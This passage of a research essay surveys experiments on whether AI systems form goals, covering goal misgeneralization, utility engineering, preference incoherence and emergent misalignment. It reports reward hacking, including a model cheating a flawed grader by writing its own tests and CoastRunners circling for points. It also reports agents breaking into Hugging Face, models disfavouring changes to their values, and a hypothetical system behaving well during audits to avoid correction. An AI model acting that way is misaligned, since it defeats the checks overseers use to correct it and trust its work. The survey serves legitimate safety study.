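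Developers can produce something that looks more like an obsession without using any reward. In 2024, Anthropic made a version of Claude that kept bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into unrelated conversations. Its researchers had found an internal feature, a pattern of activity in the network, that corresponded to the bridge, and they amplified it. Nobody had rewarded the model for talking about bridges or persuaded it that they mattered, though someone who read only the conversations might have thought it loved the bridge. The case is little evidence of how often ordinary training would have such an effect, but it is another reason to be careful about inferring a goal from what a model keeps talking about.

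### Skill that serves the wrong goal

Some much simpler systems have behaved more as if they had goals. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

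DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards along the way can help an agent learn, but can also change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". For potential-based rewards, the designer gives each point on the course a value that rises towards the finish. The boat gains the difference when it moves to a point with a higher value and loses it when it moves back. A boat that circles in the lagoon ends where it started, so its gains and losses cancel out (ignoring any discount for later rewards).

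Dung cites the boat in support of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward, even a meaningless one, as long as the reward isn't too rare for the system to learn from. He leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and it seems unlikely that an agent would learn law or medicine from hitting targets in a lagoon. Language models partly avoid this difficulty because they get much of their breadth from pretraining, so an odd reward only has to change how they use it. METR's August 2026 finding that OpenAI's agents were interested in how their test was scored suggests that scores can matter to very capable systems too.

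Dung also suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal. That may be right for the boat, but the agent in the coin experiment learned a different goal from the one its reward favoured.

That experiment was one of several that Langosco and colleagues presented at a conference in 2022. In another, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The target in training had always been a yellow line, so the reward never depended on whether the agent was following colour or shape.

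The agent that most resembles the sand counter had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of keys it already had. The agent now pursued keys for their own sake, although they had only been a means of opening chests.

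Langosco and colleagues also proposed a more exact test for having a goal. It compares two explanations of the path that a system takes:

- p(path | agent) is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some reward or other.
- p(path | device) is its probability if the system is just following a fixed rule.

If a system is more likely to be pursuing a goal than not, but still earns little of the intended reward, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. One experiment tested this with an agent that had learned to reach a particular square in a small grid. When the target was moved and the agent went to the old square, the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was more than 99.9%. When the starting point was moved instead and the agent got stuck, the probability was about 7%. It would be very useful to run the same test on a language model with a fondness for goblins,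 but the calculation quickly becomes impossible as the environment gets more complex.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a looser standard. They attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, and explicitly don't require an inner desire. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and kept losing points.

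Shah and colleagues also found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample conversations in which a user asked for the value of an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the model asked what the letters stood for before answering. Every sample had two unknown letters. When the user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to always ask at least one question. This habit came from the ten samples and would have disappeared when the conversation ended.

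### What later experiments found

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents showed surprisingly orderly preferences when they met objects they had never seen in training. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one kind of object and some with two kinds in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, placing each pair in a maze and recording which object the agent reached first.

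To see whether the choices fitted together, they gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that an object whose score is one point higher than another's wins about 73% of the time. They worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in the training had required the agents to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects.

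Preferences from the first stage of training also tended to survive the second, even when they were irrelevant to the new task. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature at the expense of the others. For example, an agent trained to seek red crosses and then black crosses tended to care a lot about crosses, but much less about blackness than an agent trained only on black crosses. These agents generally put shape before colour, whereas the agent with the yellow gem did the opposite, so the results of one experiment can't safely be applied to another. These were also small networks in simple mazes, and a language model goes through many more stages of training. But if its early preferences persist in the same way, a developer who adds a good goal late in training can't assume that it has replaced the earlier ones.

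Other results are more encouraging. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after the coin itself. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. The agent received no information about rewards in those levels, but it ended up seeking the coin.

The experiments, including these repairs, support the conclusion that unintended preferences easily arise alongside the intended ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim, that the only preferences current training instils with special ease are complex, weird and unintended. The goblins were weird and unintended, but the training that produced them presumably also made the Nerdy personality playful, as OpenAI intended. A few well-placed coins were also enough to produce a simple preference that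 the researchers intended.

### Whether developers can remove odd preferences

A developer could say that the goblins were just a bug, and that finding and fixing bugs is routine. OpenAI found the cause, and it says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing its models' behavior. Companies can also act quickly. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi released a model on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later with a version that repeated itself less.

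Developers may even be able to stop a habit from spreading in the first place. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the training of their small models:

total loss = error on the new examples + drift from the original model's answers when there is no special instruction

The model could then learn to mention goblins under the instruction it was training with, but paid a price if its ordinary behaviour changed. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned goblins when the training instruction was simply to be a helpful assistant:

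| Model | Penalty | Under the training instruction | Under other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0 | 6.1 |

A similar penalty worked against reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model wrote its own test and the test ran without an error. After ordinary training, the model cheated in about half of its answers, and in 53.6% of them when its instructions forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of its improvement at solving the problems honestly. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, likewise recommends pursuing a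 reward while staying close to a reference behaviour. However, if the original model already has an odd preference, such as a fondness for goblins, the penalty will help to preserve it.

The timing of the goblin case is less reassuring, because OpenAI measured the habit in November 2025 but didn't find its source until after it had launched GPT-5.4. By then the next model was already in training, and OpenAI released it with the habit and an instruction to suppress it. The instruction didn't remove the underlying preference, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction. The programming experiment suggests that an instruction would be a poor safeguard against a dangerous preference.

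The delay may partly reflect how harmless the goblins were. OpenAI had no strong reason to hurry in November, and would surely have put more people on the problem if the model had been recommending poisons. But this quirk was unusually easy to find, because anyone could see a goblin in an answer and researchers could count goblins by searching for a word. If a model had instead learned to put slightly more effort into tasks that involved counting, researchers would have had no such word to search for, and users might only have thought the model was good at counting.

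The goblins were probably also easy to remove because the model wasn't trying to keep them. OpenAI retired a personality and filtered the data, and its models showed no sign of preferring to keep their metaphors. If Bostrom is right, a system with a final goal would have a reason to preserve it. A system that also understood its own training might behave well during an audit so that nobody would change it, and removing a verbal tic gives developers no practice at handling that.

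## What current models prefer, and whether capability changes it

Researchers can look for preferences less obvious than a fondness for goblins by making a model choose between two outcomes, repeating this thousands of times with different pairs, and checking whether its choices are consistent with one another. The choices are surprisingly consistent, especially in more capable models. It is less clear whether a model would act to bring about the outcomes it chooses.

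### Inferring what a model prefers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

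They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the model considers it, so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much its utility varies, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If a parrot scores one point more than a houseplant on average, and each has a σ² of 0.5, the model will choose the parrot with a probability of Φ(1), or about 84%.

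A model that chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea has no consistent ranking of the three. If a model decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a loop like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge also chose more decisively, and utilities fitted to their choices predicted those choices more accurately. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

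The more capable models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because their pretraining data overlap. Capability and preferences were correlated in this group of models, but that is weak evidence about an AI built differently.

The preferences themselves were sometimes disturbing, though hardly trivial. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To estimate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

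U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (difference in b ÷ a). A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of about 10, while half that difference gives a rate of only about 3. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a fairly modest difference in utility.

Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed. This resembles goal preservation, but the models were only choosing between descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

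### The same choice in a different task

People often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests whether models do this too by describing a medical treatment either by how many people it saves or by how many die. Researchers also distinguish stated preferences, which a model reports when asked, from revealed preferences, which its choices in concrete cases show. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a direct comparison found that the two differ substantially, and another study found that whether a model's values look consistent depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

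Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the utilities they measured stayed stable under changes such as translation, different option labels and unrelated text before the question, but none of these changed the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task by giving five models the same choice as a bare question, and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

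In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on qualities such as having better "vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing how much randomness the model used did so in 8 of 150 (5%).

In another experiment, they inferred utilities for 50 outcomes. The ranking was very similar from one task to another, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the trade-offs changed even more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions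 when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

The task affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that greater capability makes preferences more uniform across tasks. A capable model may be better at working out what suits each kind of writing, without its own preferences changing. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what users expected.

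### Whether a model works for what it prefers

If someone won't make even a small effort to get what they say they prefer, the preference may not matter much to them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models for this, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first inferred each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving people of a particular nationality or animals of a particular species. On average, the utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used to infer them.

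They then asked each model to enter a writing competition. Its task was to write an essay, the abstract of a grant proposal, or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a text from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models acted as judges and compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other differences between the prompts:

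| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model ranks high | Offers an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers to fund something harmful | Offers no outcome | 40.5% |

Urging the model to do its best clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering it an outcome it preferred clearly improved the work in none. The models therefore had room to improve and the judges could notice improvement, but the models' own preferences made no detectable difference.

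The models did worse work when it would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, which is some evidence that the models took the imaginary sponsor seriously. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes Zhou and Ackerman chose. This training seems to have affected how the models worked, while a preference for saving one species over another showed up only when someone asked about it.

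Preferences might matter more when the task involves a choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Preferences that affect so little of what a model does don't look like goals by Dung's standard. The sand counter, by contrast, would write the best grant proposal it could if the sponsor promised it a new optical counter.

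### Without a task

We often learn what people care about from how they spend their free time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, their conversations drifted towards spiritual themes.

Few people would call spiritual questions trivial. The conversations may not have mattered to anyone else, but the widower's study of Old Norse doesn't matter to anyone else either, and most of us think it is worthwhile.

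It is also doubtful that the copies were aiming for anything. Each was replying to a partner with the same leanings, so if every reply was slightly more solemn than the last, a leaning too weak to notice in an ordinary conversation could make a long one very strange. Similarly, two polite friends who each try to sound a little more enthusiastic than the other can end up calling a mediocre film a masterpiece. The copies would have given better evidence of a goal if they had returned to spiritual themes after an interruption, or given up something else to discuss them.

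The results of Trhlik and colleagues count against the idea that removing the task shows what a model is like underneath. Asking the bare question made models reason formally, much as they did for a school essay, and produced some of the most unusual rankings. An open conversation may likewise have its own effects.

The same caution applies to reports of which tasks a model prefers. Trhlik and colleagues say that Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report published with the model) found that the model's choices changed substantially depending on who asked and how, though the test covered only a narrow scenario about welfare. Some task preferences are easier to interpret. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reluctance to help poison a city's water isn't petty, and its developers wouldn't want to remove it.

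### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

The sand counter is extremely consistent, since everything it does is for the sake of the count. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, consider another way for a capable AI to go wrong. It might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes don't serve any goal. To measure how far a model's errors are of this kind, they divide them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

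incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose two machines each count a tray of 100 grains three times. The first reports 109, 110 and 111. Its average is 10 too high, so its bias² is 100. Its variance is about 0.7, so its incoherence is less than 1%. The second reports 88, 100 and 112. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 96 and its incoherence is 100%. The two machines have almost the same total error, but only the first is consistently wrong in one direction.

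Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were more incoherent.

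Greater capability had no consistent effect on incoherence. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the rise was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model's total error falls, because it measures the share of error that comes from variance. If a model's bias² falls from 60 to 10 and its variance from 40 to 20, its total error drops from 100 to 30, but its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

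The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point on a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at heading for the lowest point than at following a steady path to it.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. An AI that was bad at following a steady path would also be bad at counting sand. It might order the right sieves, forget about them, and start rewriting its inventory software instead. It could still do serious damage, for example by flooding a village through carelessness.

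In these experiments, however, the training objective matched the correct answer well. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers rewarded the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improved. Variance may also be easier to reduce than bias. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. An AI usually can't repeat an action in the world and take the average, but it might learn to check its work and correct mistakes.

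Low bias on a test also wouldn't rule out a hidden goal. Suppose the sand counter had to pass a chemistry exam before anyone would let it run a factory. It would try to answer correctly, so any mistakes might well be random. Its answers would then look incoherent, even if it pursued sand consistently.

This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models were more coherent, because a model can choose consistently between A and B and still act inconsistently over hundreds of steps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that newer systems can sometimes keep up an unintended course of action for much longer. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, so we can't infer from their results how steady the latest ones are.

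### Whether knowledge brings values with it

Even a steady AI might not have a petty goal if it learned what matters to people while it was learning everything else. This is roughly the view of Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, who argues as follows:

1. An intelligent system can't examine everything it could do, because there are far too many possibilities.
2. It therefore needs values to pick out the relevant possibilities.
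3. A language model learns these values from human writing, together with its knowledge.
4. So its intelligence and its values aren't independent, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it.

Heylighen illustrates the first step with a 500-word answer. If each word could be any of 10,000, the number of possible answers would be 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰, far too many for any computer to compare. A language model avoids this comparison by selecting a plausible next word, and what is plausible depends on the values of the people whose writing it learned from. Heylighen thinks a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because hardly anything in its training would make that a plausible continuation.

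Heylighen doesn't think language models have goals of their own. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and evolution has given them ways of telling good from bad, such as a dislike of bitter food, which may be poisonous. A model has no such need, so he says its preferences are acquired and its goals come from its users. He also expects its answers in different contexts to imply inconsistent values, which fits what Trhlik and colleagues found.

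The second step is the weakest. Heylighen calculates that a chess game could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, yet chess programs play very well with the single goal of winning. They use shortcuts suited to that goal to ignore most possible moves. A sand counter could similarly ignore whatever had nothing to do with sand. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts work only in narrow areas, and that a system devoted to one goal couldn't cope with the variety of the real world. It would certainly need a very broad sense of relevance to deal with storms, governments and broken sieves, but it could still care about them solely for their effect on the count.

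Human writing also contains much more than good advice, so a model that predicts it well must be able to continue both a sermon and a murderer's speech in a crime novel. Heylighen thinks that most writing expresses values its readers accept, which may explain why a model's usual answers are decent. But the model must also have learned how people who reject those values talk, and further training could make it talk like them more often.

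Even if Heylighen is right about language models, he has shown only that one kind of AI is unlikely to care only about counting grains of sand. To refute the thesis, he would also need to show that nobody could build such an AI in another way, or by giving a language model a great deal of extra training.

### What happens when conduct changes

Experiments that give models extra training partly test Heylighen's view. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) describes work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to do one harmful thing, such as writing unsafe code. The models then did other harmful things they hadn't been trained to do, such as giving malicious advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Follow-up studies suggest that a single direction in a model's internal activity may cause many kinds of misconduct.

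If a model kept its knowledge while its conduct changed, knowledge and conduct can't be as closely tied as Heylighen suggests. Measuring how much it kept would require comparing its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after the extra training. Harmful advice alone is weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge, because a damaged model might recommend something dangerous by mistake. But advice that was both harmful and well informed would be hard to explain unless the model had kept much of what it knew.

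Emergent misalignment also supports part of what Heylighen says, since it suggests that a model's values are connected and developers can't edit them one at a time. But values can be closely connected to each other without being closely connected to knowledge, so many of a model's values could change together while its knowledge stays the same.

Cho and colleagues tested whether models confuse different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very bad to very good, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but several models' ratings were clearly related (0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B, for example). On a scale from −10 to 10, a smaller Qwen model rated the grammar of a sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77, though it had no grammatical mistakes.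 The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

Similarly, when a sentence mentioned a watch or a clock in the background, many models rated its economic value lower if the person in the sentence was doing something wrong.

The evidence on whether capability removes this confusion is mixed. The large commercial models didn't show it, but some small commercial ones did when judging prices. Among models of known size, the number of parameters barely correlated with the confusion (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). Cho and colleagues also found it inside models that had only been pretrained. They suspect it arises partly because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and much else.

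This supports Heylighen's claim that models pick up values along with knowledge, but it fits poorly with his claim that values help them think. To test whether moral information was interfering with other judgements, Cho and colleagues found the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to morality and reversed the activity along it. In the smaller Qwen model, this reduced the correlation between the model's moral judgements and people's from 0.92 to as little as 0.68. But its judgements of grammar improved, and the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the sizes of animals, didn't change consistently.

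So interfering with a model's moral judgement can leave some of its other abilities intact or even improve them. But the experiment tested only ratings, so it doesn't show that the altered model could still write software or plan a factory, or that it would pursue different goals. A model that judged morality badly might still behave well out of habit.

Cho and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment happens because models already represent different kinds of good close together, so training that changes one also changes the others. They haven't yet tested this. If they are right, developers may find it hard to make a model bad in just one way. A trivial preference might be easier to add on its own, because counting sand is neither good nor bad and training a model to do it needn't change its other values.
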